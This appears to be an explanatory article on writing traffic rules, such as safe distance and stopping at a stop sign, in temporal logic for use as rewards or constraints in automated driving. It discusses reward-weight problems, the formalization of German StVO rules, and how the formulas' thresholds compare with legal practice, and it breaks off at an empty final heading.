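# Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic as Rewards and Constraints for Automated Driving

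## Why driving rewards are hard to set, and what logic offers

In automated driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a human driver. The software has to obey the traffic code, but legislators wrote traffic codes for people, in ordinary language that leaves a good deal to common sense and the courts. Some robotics researchers rewrite parts of these codes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. A traffic rule written this way is called a *formalized rule*. A computer can check it against a vehicle's trajectory, the sequence of its positions, speeds and other states over time, to determine whether the vehicle kept the rule.

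Traffic rules written in temporal logic can be used to check recorded drives. They also appeal to people who train driving software, because the usual way of defining good driving for it works badly.

### Rewards and their weights

Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each moment the software receives a state: where the ego vehicle is (the vehicle whose behaviour it plans), how fast it moves, what surrounds it. It then picks an action, such as braking. Its *policy* is the mapping from each state to a probability for each possible action. After every action a reward function returns a number, the *reward*, and the sum of these numbers over a whole drive is the *return*:

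G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, *s* is a state and *a* is an action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimizes.

There is no agreed measure of good driving, so designers build a *composite reward*, which adds up weighted terms such as progress, comfort and collision penalties. The weights can determine which of two drives scores higher. In an invented example, two drives cover the same route smoothly and without collisions. The reward gives 10 points for arriving, takes off 0.05 points per second, and takes off w points for each red light the ego vehicle runs. Drive A runs one red light and arrives after 180 seconds. Drive B waits 40 seconds at that light and arrives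 after 220 seconds.

- Drive A scores 10 − 9 − w = 1 − w.
- Drive B scores 10 − 11 = −1.

With w = 1, drive A scores 0 and drive B scores −1, so A wins. With w = 3, A scores −2 and B still scores −1, so B wins. The two drives tie at w = 2, which equals the reward lost to a 40-second delay. If the light stays red for 80 seconds, B's score drops to −3, below A's −2, so w = 3 is too low.

If w is set to 100, a half-trained policy can score better by staying parked than by practising. If it runs a red light on one drive in five, it loses 20 points per drive on average, while a car that stays parked for a five-minute episode loses only 15.

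Published rewards have had the same problem. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and could compute, for nine of them, the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and the return of a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crashing car had the higher return. The team then calculated how often a policy could crash before its return fell below that of not driving at all. Even under the strictest function, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still score higher than parking. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where road standards hardly apply. All eight teams that described how they set their rewards had tuned weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

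The parking problem above is an argument for lenient penalties, because a policy that faces the full penalty for crashes from the start may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right to me, but it assumes that somebody knows the true value.

Adding terms to a reward creates new loopholes. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA with Roach, a popular composite reward that rewards the car at every moment for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward for speed. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green for a short one, and some policies learned to wait through the green for the next red. The replacement reward in *CaRL* depends only on the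 share of the route completed. It multiplies that share by a factor below one for lesser faults such as speeding, and it ends the episode at a collision or a red-light violation. The resulting planner scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, 42 points above Roach, partly because the simpler reward worked with far larger training runs. The designers still had to choose the factors for lesser faults.

### What the reviews found about traffic rules

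Traffic law has played a small part in driving rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and conformance with traffic rules. The traffic-rule terms were mostly basic: staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit, keeping a minimum headway, and in a few special scenarios right of way or the correct lane for a turn. No paper strictly enforced the speed limit. Designers penalized speeding by degree, so a policy could offset a small violation with enough progress. The review also found no mechanism for complying with several laws at once, or for relaxing one law when circumstances call for it. Most of the papers added their terms together, which gives safety the same weight as progress.

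*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) later found a similar pattern in around 100 papers that use CARLA. About seventy include a collision penalty, while seven include a term for infractions such as running red lights or ignoring stop signs. Eight papers, including some of those seven, end the training episode at an infraction, so the gap is somewhat narrower than it looks.

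Since 2024, some designers have derived the weights from a ranking of objectives. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues arrange the objectives in levels and compute the weight of each level below the traffic rules as a power of one base number, so that lower levels count for less. Speeding and red-light violations receive a fixed reward of −1, and the reward function omits yielding to pedestrians and other complex rules. Collision rates at intersections without signals fell by 21% on average compared with baseline rewards, though the team still tuned the weight on collisions and arrivals by experiment. The group's next paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), still describes weighted sums as common practice and hard to tune, and moves the priority order into the learning algorithm.

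Other teams have stopped writing their own reward and use a benchmark's score instead, a habit that the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as common. The benchmark is usually NAVSIM, which simulates a few seconds of a planned drive and grades it. The second version of its score does contain traffic rules. *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the formula:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

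The four factors in front stand for no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The bracket contains progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. A plan that runs a red light gets zero for traffic lights and therefore zero overall, however quick and smooth it is. This improves on the invented example because it doesn't require choosing a value of w.

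The weights inside the bracket still affect how the agent drives. *Driving on Registers* (2026) compares an agent that uses the benchmark's default weights (from the first version of the score) with one that uses retuned weights, and the retuned agent plans much shorter and less aggressive trajectories. The rule factors also contain numeric thresholds. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car gets full marks for direction if it travels less than 2 metres in an oncoming lane within one second, half marks from 2 to 6 metres, and none beyond that. Lane keeping allows a car to be half a metre off the centreline for two seconds.

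*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt among these recent systems to put a traffic code into a reward. It expresses UK Highway Code rules on speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users in first-order logic, which has no built-in operators for time. For each action the policy might take, a program projects the car's motion a short way ahead and scores every applicable rule +1 if kept and −1 if broken. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus, minus a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. On held-out simulator data, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

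Averaging over the rules gives each one the same weight. The rules come from the Highway Code, but their relative weights do not, and the designers also set the bonus and the expert penalty by hand. An action that keeps the speed and distance rules but fails to yield to a pedestrian scores about 0.37 before the expert penalty, compared with 1.05 for an action that keeps all three rules.

### Writing the law in logic

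Formalizing traffic rules means taking requirements from the law and stating them precisely enough for a machine to use. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drawing on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Others have covered overtaking, two-way roads and intersections, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) covers the 14 junction rules of the UK Highway Code. With this approach, designers don't have to invent the requirements themselves, and anyone can check the formal version against the legal text.

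A plain penalty can handle a speed limit. Many duties depend on context or on what happened earlier, as Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*; their example is the duty to drive fast enough not to impede traffic. Temporal logic copes with this by combining simple true-or-false statements, called predicates, with a few operators. Take the rule "do not pass a red light" and two predicates: *red* (the ego vehicle's light is red) and *cross* (the ego vehicle is crossing the stop line). The rule becomes

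always (red implies not cross)

"Always" means that the bracketed formula must hold at every moment of the drive. "Implies" links a condition to a duty and fails only when the condition is true and the duty is unmet, here when the car crosses on red. While the light is green, the formula holds whatever the car does. It also holds on a road with no traffic lights, where the rule counts as kept only because its condition never comes true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) builds its rules on this pattern and puts legal exceptions into the condition.

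The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), by Manas, Keser and Knoll, states the red-light rule as a requirement that a car facing a red light eventually stop before the intersection, where "eventually" means at some moment from now on. A driver who sees a red light far ahead, slows down, and rolls through after it has turned green breaks this version of the rule without having run a red light.

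"Once" looks backwards and means at some moment up to now. It helps when the check takes place after the event:

always (in the junction implies not once (red and cross))

A car inside the junction must not have crossed the line on red. This version is also flawed, because the operator "once" covers the whole drive so far, so a single violation at the first junction makes the formula false at every later junction.

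Adding a time limit fixes this, and temporal logics differ in how they handle time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a drive as a series of steps and expresses their order (before, after, until). Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches intervals to the operators, so a rule can include "once within the last ten seconds". The safe-distance rule used by Huang and colleagues needs such an interval, because it requires a driver to keep a safe distance from the car ahead except during a fixed recovery time after another car has cut in. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends MTL to real-valued signals that vary continuously in time, such as speed in metres per second. In STL, *cross* can become a comparison between the positions of the front bumper and the line. The formula then yields a number, called its robustness, for how far the car stayed behind the line or went over it. Robustness is positive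 when the car kept the rule and negative when it broke it.

A formalized rule can enter a driving system as a reward or as a constraint. Huang and colleagues use robustness as the reward in training. Manas and colleagues describe planners that treat a rule as a hard constraint, which the planner may not break, and penalize violations instead where the law allows exceptions. In the invented example, a constraint rules out drive A, so w is no longer needed. If the rule is a reward, it is still weighed against progress and comfort, and someone has to decide how many seconds a metre over the line is worth. If two rules conflict, someone also has to rank them, for instance in a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a priority order.

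Even with a constraint, someone must decide whether amber counts as red and whether crossing is measured at the bumper or the front axle. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) adds STL formulas to a simple highway simulator whose original reward had only a speed term and a collision term. One formula defines a car ahead as "too close" when both its coordinates fall below 0.1 in the simulator's units. A person chose 0.1, much as a person chose w. The difference may be that a definition of "too close" can be checked against a statute, a court ruling or a record of how people drive, whereas a weight of 3 on red lights cannot. This leaves open whether the arbitrary weights are gone or the choice has moved into the rules and their definitions.

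## From legal text to logical formula

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed a four-step procedure for turning traffic law into formulas and applied it to German motorways and intersections. The same group runs CommonRoad, a benchmark suite for motion planning, the part of driving software that picks a path and speeds for the next few seconds. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) write in *No More Traffic Tickets* that they want traffic rules stated explicitly in one place, because the rules are usually implicit in many separate parts of the driving software.

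### The four steps

Maierhofer and colleagues set out the procedure in 2020 alongside their motorway rules. They first collect the legal sources for a rule, which include the statute, court decisions, legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They then restate the rule in precise ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers can check it. Next, they break the restated rule into predicates and functions, defined so that other rules can reuse them. Finally, they combine these into a temporal logic formula.

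The statute alone is often not detailed enough to formalize. The German road traffic regulation (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO) bans overtaking on the right without defining overtaking. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, German courts have ruled that passing is enough, so a driver who stays in the right-hand lane and passes a car in the lane to the left is overtaking. An engineer reading only the statute might assume that overtaking also requires changing lanes and moving back.

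Maierhofer and colleagues attribute the law's looseness to the need for courts to decide cases on poor evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the scene around it and can measure compliance exactly. This explains only part of the problem. Section 3(2) of the StVO, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, forbids motorists to drive so slowly "without good reason" that they impede traffic, and better recordings would not settle what a good reason is. The Munich version counts only a slow vehicle ahead, a short range of sight, a lower speed limit coming up, or the maximum speed for that type of vehicle as good reasons, so it does not excuse a driver who goes slowly because of a damaged tyre.

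### The safe-distance rule

Section 4(1) of the StVO requires a driver who follows another vehicle to keep, "as a rule", enough distance to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The same section restricts when a driver may brake, so the Munich group split it into two rules. The first, R_G1, requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from all vehicles ahead in its lane, so that it would not hit any of them if one or more suddenly stopped. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has a fixed time from the start of the cut-in to restore the safe distance.

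This needs four predicates, for the ego vehicle and some other vehicle *o*:

- in_same_lane(ego, o): the two vehicles occupy at least one common lane, even if only with a wheel.
- in_front_of(ego, o): the rear bumper of *o* is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.
- cut_in(o, ego): *o* occupies more than one lane, one of them the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's lane.
- keeps_safe_distance(ego, o): the gap exceeds a distance computed from both speeds, both braking strengths and a reaction time.

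With T for the recovery time, the formula is:

G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o) ∧ ¬O⟨0,T⟩( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) ) ⟹ keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )

G ("globally") means always. The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟹ means "implies". O⟨0,T⟩ ("once") means at least once between T seconds ago and now, and P ("previously") means at the time step just before. The formula means that, at every moment, if the other vehicle shares a lane with the ego vehicle, is in front of it, and has not started to cut in within the last T seconds, then the ego vehicle keeps a safe distance from it.

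The operator P expresses the words "start to". Suppose T is 3 seconds, the group's own value, and a car begins to cut in at second 10 and takes 2 seconds to move across. The bracketed condition, "cutting in now, but not a moment ago", is true only at second 10, so the duty returns after second 13. Without P, the condition would stay true until second 12, and the ego vehicle would have until second 15. A slower cut-in would then give the ego vehicle more time, which contradicts the restated rule.

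The group checks the formula separately against every other vehicle within sensor range. If car B cuts in between the ego vehicle and car A, the exception applies only to B, so the ego vehicle must keep its distance from A throughout.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* derives a shorter, unconditional rule from the same StVO sentence: always keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When another car cuts in too closely, the driver behind breaks this rule at once, but has 3 seconds to restore the distance under the Munich rule. Either reading is defensible, because "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions without naming any. The choice could matter outside engineering, since the applicants on a project page of the German Research Foundation (DFG) promise a tool that removes ambiguity from formalized traffic rules and supports court judgments, even in cases that involve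 only human drivers. A formula removes ambiguity by picking one reading, and here the two readings lead to different conclusions about who was at fault.

### The stop-sign rule

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff followed the same four steps in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022). Sign 206 of the StVO, the stop sign, requires a driver to stop and give way, which they treat as separate duties. For giving way, they assign each traffic sign a priority number for each turning direction. A stop sign gets 1, a give-way sign 2, no sign 3, and a priority road 5 for traffic going straight. Their priority rule, R-IN4, compares the numbers of two vehicles.

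The duty to stop becomes R-IN1. In the restated version, the ego vehicle must stop in front of the stop line for at least a set duration, here called W, before it enters the intersection:

G( passing_stop_line(ego) ∧ at_traffic_sign(ego, stop) ∧ ¬relevant_traffic_light(ego) ⟹ O( G⟨0,W⟩( stop_line_in_front(ego) ∧ in_standstill(ego) ) ) )

The vehicle is passing the stop line if the line is in front of it now but not at the next time step. A relevant traffic light is one that is switched on, so the stop sign counts again when the lights are off. The outer G covers the whole drive, while the inner G⟨0,W⟩ covers a stretch of W seconds. The formula requires that whenever the ego vehicle is passing the stop line, a stop sign applies to it, and no working traffic light does, a stretch of W seconds must have begun earlier in which the vehicle stood still with the line in front of it.

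The group sets W to 3 seconds. A car that stops at the line for 4 seconds before driving on follows the rule, while one that stops for 2 seconds or rolls across at walking pace breaks it.

Unlike the "once" in R_G1, the "once" in R-IN1 has no time limit, so a driver who stops properly at one stop sign would satisfy the formula at every later stop sign in the same recording. The group avoids this by assuming that each evaluated scenario contains only one intersection, and adds that a real vehicle could refresh the scenario often. This fix is workable, but it is not part of the formula. The problem also shows a limit of the procedure. The lawyers check the English or German sentence at the second step, and in that sentence the stop clearly belongs to the intersection ahead. A lawyer who approved it would have no occasion to notice that the formula also accepts a stop at an earlier intersection.

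The British counterpart, Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, tells drivers to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* quotes an earlier LTL version: if there is a stop sign, then always (stop until (there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the vehicle enters)). This formula combines stopping and giving way and sets no minimum duration for the stop, so a momentary halt is enough if the gap is there. Taken literally, it also wrongly requires a car that has entered the junction and driven off to enter again, because "until" requires its second part to happen eventually and "always" repeats that requirement at every moment.

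### What the two rule sets cover

The 2020 paper contains nine rules for motorways and the 2022 paper five for intersections. The group publishes further rules online.

| Rule | Duty of the ego vehicle | Main source in the StVO |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance from vehicles ahead | § 4(1) |
| R_G2 | Do not brake abruptly without reason | § 4(1) |
| R_G3 | Respect the speed limits set by signs, vehicle type, range of sight and the need to slow gently for a lower limit | §§ 3, 18 |
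| R_G4 | Do not impede traffic by driving too slowly | §§ 1(2), 3(2) |
| R_I1 | Do not stop, except in congestion or behind a standing vehicle | §§ 12(1), 18(8) |
| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions for queues, broad lane markings and access ramps | §§ 7, 7a |
| R_I3 | Do not reverse or make a U-turn | § 18(7) |
| R_I4 | Leave an emergency lane free in slow or congested traffic | § 11(2) |
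| R_I5 | Do not move into the rightmost lane while a vehicle ahead is joining from a ramp | § 1(2) |
| R-IN1 | Stop at a stop sign | §§ 8(1), 41(1) |
| R-IN2 | Do not pass a red light, or a yellow one if moderate braking would suffice to stop | § 37(1) |
| R-IN3 | Give way to traffic from the right where neither vehicle has priority | § 8(1) |
| R-IN4 | Do not endanger a vehicle that has the right of way | § 39(2) |
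| R-IN5 | Do not endanger oncoming traffic when turning left | § 9(3), (4) |

The group picked motorway rules that drivers need often and that draw on several legal sources. These rules assume right-hand traffic, no intersections and a physical barrier between opposing directions. Formal rules are needed more at intersections. Priority mistakes caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and turning, reversing, U-turns and pulling out caused another 18.9%, while following too closely caused 16.1%.

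The group states that the intersection set also ignores police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and crossings. It assumes the ego vehicle has a clear view and does not cover congestion, waiting inside the intersection or behaviour on the approach. These are large gaps for city driving. A car that turns left, lets oncoming cars pass and then drives at a pedestrian in the side road satisfies all five rules, even though that pedestrian has priority under rule 170 of the UK Highway Code.

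### Rules that hold because nothing happened

R_G1 and R-IN1 share the form "always (condition implies duty)", so a drive on which the condition never comes true satisfies them vacuously.

Compliance figures can mislead when a rule's condition never arises. Every vehicle in the group's motorway recordings satisfied R_I3 and R_I4. R_I3 bans reversing and U-turns at all times, so the drivers did comply with it. R_I4 requires an emergency lane only in slow or congested traffic, and the recordings contained no situation that called for one, so its 100% compliance rate is not evidence of how drivers behave in a traffic jam.

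*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* measures violations both as a share of the whole recording and as a share of the time in which a rule's condition was true. One rule requires a safe distance to the car behind when changing lane. Its condition is true only for an instant, so violations almost disappear in the first measure, but the second shows that about one lane change in four broke the rule. A violation rate close to 100% on the second measure would probably indicate a mistake in the formula.

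The second measure depends on where the exceptions appear in the formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts them in the condition, so a car must not pass on the right if traffic is not dense, the car is not on an acceleration lane, and so on. In R_I2, Maierhofer and colleagues put them in the duty instead. If the ego vehicle is faster than a vehicle to its left, then that vehicle must be in a queue and the ego vehicle only slightly faster, or another exception must hold. "Condition and no exception implies duty" is logically equivalent to "condition implies duty or exception", so moving an exception never changes whether a drive satisfies the rule, but it does change the statistics. A car that passes a queue on the right at slightly higher speed counts as a case where the rule did not apply if the exception is in the condition, and as compliance if it is in the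 duty.

A driver can also satisfy a conditional rule by avoiding its condition. A car that waits forever in front of an intersection satisfies R-IN1 to R-IN5, because these rules restrict entering but never require it. The parked car in the discussion of rewards poses the same problem. The motorway set contains rules against such behavior, R_I1 on stopping and R_G4 on driving too slowly.

### Other formal languages

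The 3-second limits in R_G1 and R-IN1 require MTL, but LTL is enough for rules that depend only on the order of events. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* uses LTL for six rules on dual carriageways, including the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns where one lane ends. Suppose the ego vehicle follows car J towards the merging point while car K is beside it in the ending lane. The formula requires that, after both J and the ego vehicle have merged, J is no longer directly in front of the ego vehicle, since K should have moved in between. The paper leaves the duty to keep right and the right of way to future work and excludes pedestrians, cyclists, indicator signals, road signs and limited visibility.

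Logic can also help with the predicates, which contain most of the detail. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first wrote the rules abstractly, then replaced each predicate with a concrete definition through verified steps, and had Isabelle generate the code that monitors a vehicle. For safe distance, this can rule out errors in the derivation, so a car that keeps the computed distance provably avoids a collision under the stated assumptions. The proof cannot show that a court would accept the definition or that the assumed braking strength holds on a wet road.

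MTL formulas leave geometry inside predicates such as in_front_of, while spatial logics express it in the formula itself. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* uses a "chop" operator, which divides a stretch of road into adjoining pieces and describes each one. A safe gap at a junction consists of three pieces in a row: the space the car occupies before the junction, free road up to the junction, and a free stretch inside it at least as long as the car. The logic does not model pavements, so it treats a pedestrian as a fixed object that is either present or absent.

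Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, add time to this with timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. For rule 171, the car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" to "on the junction". It may enter the junction only after it has noticed the stop sign and the solid line, spent some time checking, and found a safe gap. They built automata for two rules and plan to run many of them side by side in a model checker, a program that explores all possible sequences of events, to find rules that contradict each other. Their example of a contradiction is the ban on passing a red light and the green arrow that permits a right turn on red. The Munich group resolved this conflict by hand, writing the arrow into R-IN2 as an exception.

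Work on space and time continues in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) and in *MakSafe*, a framework by Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026). They argue that many formalizations check a drive only at evenly spaced moments, which takes a lot of computation or risks missing what happens in between. Their program moves from one decision to the next and returns a separate verdict for each option. In their test, a car at 5 m/s is about to enter one of two lanes, each with a vehicle 5.5 metres ahead. The vehicle in the left lane also drives at 5 m/s, so the gap stays constant. The one in the right lane drives at 2 m/s, so the gap closes at 3 m/s and would be gone in 1.8 seconds, which breaks a two-second rule. A formula such as R_G1 is evaluated on one trajectory at a time, so a planner would need to check each option separately. MakSafe so far contains only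 this rule and one for identifying the vehicle in front, and neither comes from a traffic code.

First-order logic, which Dagda and colleagues used for their Highway Code rewards, can describe objects and relations ("every pedestrian on the crossing") but has no operators for time. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that authors who use logics without such operators have to put time inside the predicates. R-IN1 would shrink to "if passing the stop line, then has stopped long enough". This formula would be easier to read but would contain less of the rule, because ordinary program code would have to work out whether the vehicle had stopped long enough.

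### Permissions and other countries' codes

Traffic codes also tell drivers what they may do, but temporal logic has no operator for "may". *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) formalizes 24 Chinese traffic laws in a language built on STL and written from the driver's point of view. Article 38 of the implementing regulations allows vehicles to pass on green. The formalized version turns this permission into a duty: a car near the line on green, with no vehicle or pedestrian that has priority in its way, must exceed 0.5 km/h within two time steps. This makes sense as a test of driving software, because a car that never moves on green is faulty, but it is stricter than the article. A car that waits forever violates this formula but satisfies the German intersection set.

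*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes defeasible deontic logic, which has separate operators for obligation, prohibition and permission and lets a stronger rule override a weaker one. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) mark the same three categories in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. They use a language model to translate twenty rules that German courts derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One clause prohibits overtaking by way of the oncoming lane where a solid line separates the lanes, but a driver who can pass without crossing the line may still overtake. The clause describes a single scene and contains no sequence or duration.

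Outside Germany and Britain, formalized rules exist mainly for China. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) translates Chinese rules on traffic lights, reserved lanes and overtaking into LTL. According to *REDriver* (2024), the language of Sun and colleagues can also express the traffic laws of Singapore. Most researchers still formalize only part of a code, such as motorway driving or basic intersections, because encoding a whole one is arduous, as Manas and colleagues note in their 2025 survey. Even a whole code would leave out the informal rules and cultural expectations of reasonable driving that Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) count among the rules of the road in *Formal methods to comply with rules*. For those, the first of the four steps has no legal text to start from.

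## Definitions and thresholds behind the formulas

R_G1 requires a safe distance but doesn't give it in metres. The predicate keeps_safe_distance determines the distance, and whoever formalizes the rule has to define that predicate because the StVO gives no figure for cars. Words such as "standing still", "congestion" and "abruptly" also need definitions, each of which compares a measured quantity with a threshold. Changing a threshold can turn a lawful drive into a violation even if the formula stays the same.

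### Safe distance

A car that brakes with constant deceleration a from speed v needs v²/2a metres to stop. When the car ahead brakes to a halt, it still rolls forward by its own braking distance. A follower therefore needs room only for the difference between the two braking distances, plus the ground it covers before its own brakes act. Maierhofer and colleagues define the safe distance this way:

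d_safe = v_ego² / (2 · a_ego) − v_o² / (2 · a_o) + v_ego · t_d

Here v_ego and v_o are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the vehicle ahead, a_ego and a_o are their maximum braking decelerations, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. For its motorway recordings, the group set a_ego to 10 m/s², a_o to 10.5 m/s² and t_d to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the ego vehicle needs 900/20 = 45 m to stop, the vehicle ahead needs 900/21 = 42.9 m, and the ego vehicle covers 30 × 0.3 = 9 m while reacting. The safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 m.

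A reaction time of 1 second raises this to 32.1 m. Keeping the short reaction time but braking at 6 m/s² instead of 10 raises it to 41.1 m.

German practice uses a simpler rule. ADAC Hessen-Thüringen's *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a guide to traffic fines that the motoring club publishes with the Hessian transport ministry, tells drivers to keep half the speedometer value, meaning a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h. This is 1.8 seconds of driving at any speed. Above 80 km/h, fines begin when the gap falls below half that distance. According to Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal handbook chapter, courts have added that the gap on a fast road must not fall below 1.5 seconds of driving, and that a gap under 0.8 seconds counts as endangering the car ahead.

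| Gap at 108 km/h, both cars equally fast | Metres |
|---|---|
| Formula with the published values | 11.1 |
| Formula with a reaction time of 1 s | 32.1 |
| Formula with own braking of 6 m/s² | 41.1 |
| Formula with both changes | 62.1 |
| Half the speedometer value | 54 |
| Courts' minimum for fast roads (1.5 s) | 45 |
| Fines begin below | 27 |
| Endangering below (0.8 s) | 24 |

A driver who follows at 11.2 m satisfies the predicate but faces a 160-euro fine and a one-month driving ban under the fine catalogue, because the gap is less than three tenths of half the speedometer value.

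The published values could suit an automated car. Section 4(1) of the StVO sets a physical test, whether the follower can stop behind the car ahead, and an automated car with quick reactions and good brakes might pass it at 11.2 m on a dry road. But the group applied the same values to human drivers, for whom a reaction time of 0.3 seconds is very optimistic, and about 37% of the vehicles still failed. A designer who wants to avoid fines as well as collisions could require the larger of the two distances.

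Unlike the half-speedometer rule, the formula accounts for the speed of the vehicle ahead. With the published values, a car at 108 km/h needs 30.5 m behind a lorry at 80 km/h, almost three times what it needs behind a car travelling at its own speed. The half-speedometer rule gives 54 m in both cases.

The formula's result depends heavily on the difference between the two cars' braking strengths. The German accident insurer BGN tells drivers to leave much more room in bad weather and gives the rule of thumb that rain doubles the braking distance. If it doubles for both cars, the result rises only from 11.1 m to 13.3 m. If it doubles only for the ego vehicle, for example because of worn tyres, the result rises to 56.1 m. Maierhofer and colleagues rely on R_G1 to cover part of the effect of weather, so an error in estimating the ego vehicle's own grip matters far more than the rain itself.

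The statute does give a number for lorries over 3.5 tonnes and buses, which must keep a distance of at least 50 m on motorways when driving faster than 50 km/h (section 4(3), in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz). For two lorries at 80 km/h, the formula with the published values gives a minimum distance of 7.8 m. A lorry driving 10 m behind another at that speed therefore satisfies R_G1, which formalizes only section 4(1), but violates section 4(3).

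*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) translates part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of careful driving intended to formalize the duty of care in tort law, into STL. The RSS distance formula has the same structure, but it allows for the follower accelerating during the reaction time and then braking from the higher speed. With the Munich values and an acceleration of 5 m/s², the maximum in the Munich table, the formula gives 16 m at 30 m/s instead of 11.1 m.

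Courts also consider how long a gap stays too short. Haufe reports that a driver is not at fault for a temporary shortfall, for instance because the car ahead suddenly braked or changed lane. Courts disagree on what counts as temporary. One ruling required the gap to be too short for at least 3 seconds or 140 m, others for 150 to 200 m, and two higher regional courts accept a brief shortfall as enough for a fine. R_G1 excuses only cut-ins, after which the driver has 3 seconds to restore the gap, matching BGN's advice. If the gap is too short for even one time step because the car ahead braked, the driver has broken the rule.

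### Stopping at a stop sign

The stop-sign rule R-IN1 requires the vehicle to stand still for 3 seconds with the stop line less than 1 m ahead. A vehicle counts as standing still if its speed is at most 0.1 m/s.

The law does not specify how long a driver must stop. The text for sign 206, in the translation that Maierhofer and colleagues use, requires a driver to "stop and give way". They list the 3 seconds in R-IN1 among their user-defined parameters. A driver who stops for one second, sees that the road is clear and drives on obeys the sign but violates R-IN1. With no legal figure to compare the threshold with, a designer can choose it about as freely as a reward weight.

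In the motorway rules, the same group set the standstill threshold at 0.01 m/s, a tenth of the 0.1 m/s used at intersections. Both values allow for measurement error. A car creeping at 0.05 m/s therefore counts as standing still at an intersection but as moving on a motorway. Both readings favour the driver, since R-IN1 requires standing still and the motorway rule R_I1 forbids it. At 0.1 m/s, a car can creep 30 cm during its 3-second stop, but this is far slower than Tesla's rolling stops at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). A low threshold makes the stopping rule sensitive to noise. At ten measurements per second, about thirty readings in a row must stay below the threshold, and one noisy value turns a proper stop into a violation.

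The 1 m zone can also make the program miss violations. R-IN1 applies when the vehicle passes the stop line, and the program detects this only if the line is less than 1 m ahead at some time step. Suppose a car passes the sign at 50 km/h without stopping, and the program receives its position every 0.1 seconds. The car moves 1.39 m between readings, so in roughly 28% of such cases no reading falls within the last metre. The program then doesn't detect that the car passed the line, and R-IN1 holds vacuously. A 5 m zone would prevent this, but a stop 4 m short of the line would then count too.

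### Congestion, abrupt braking and impeding traffic

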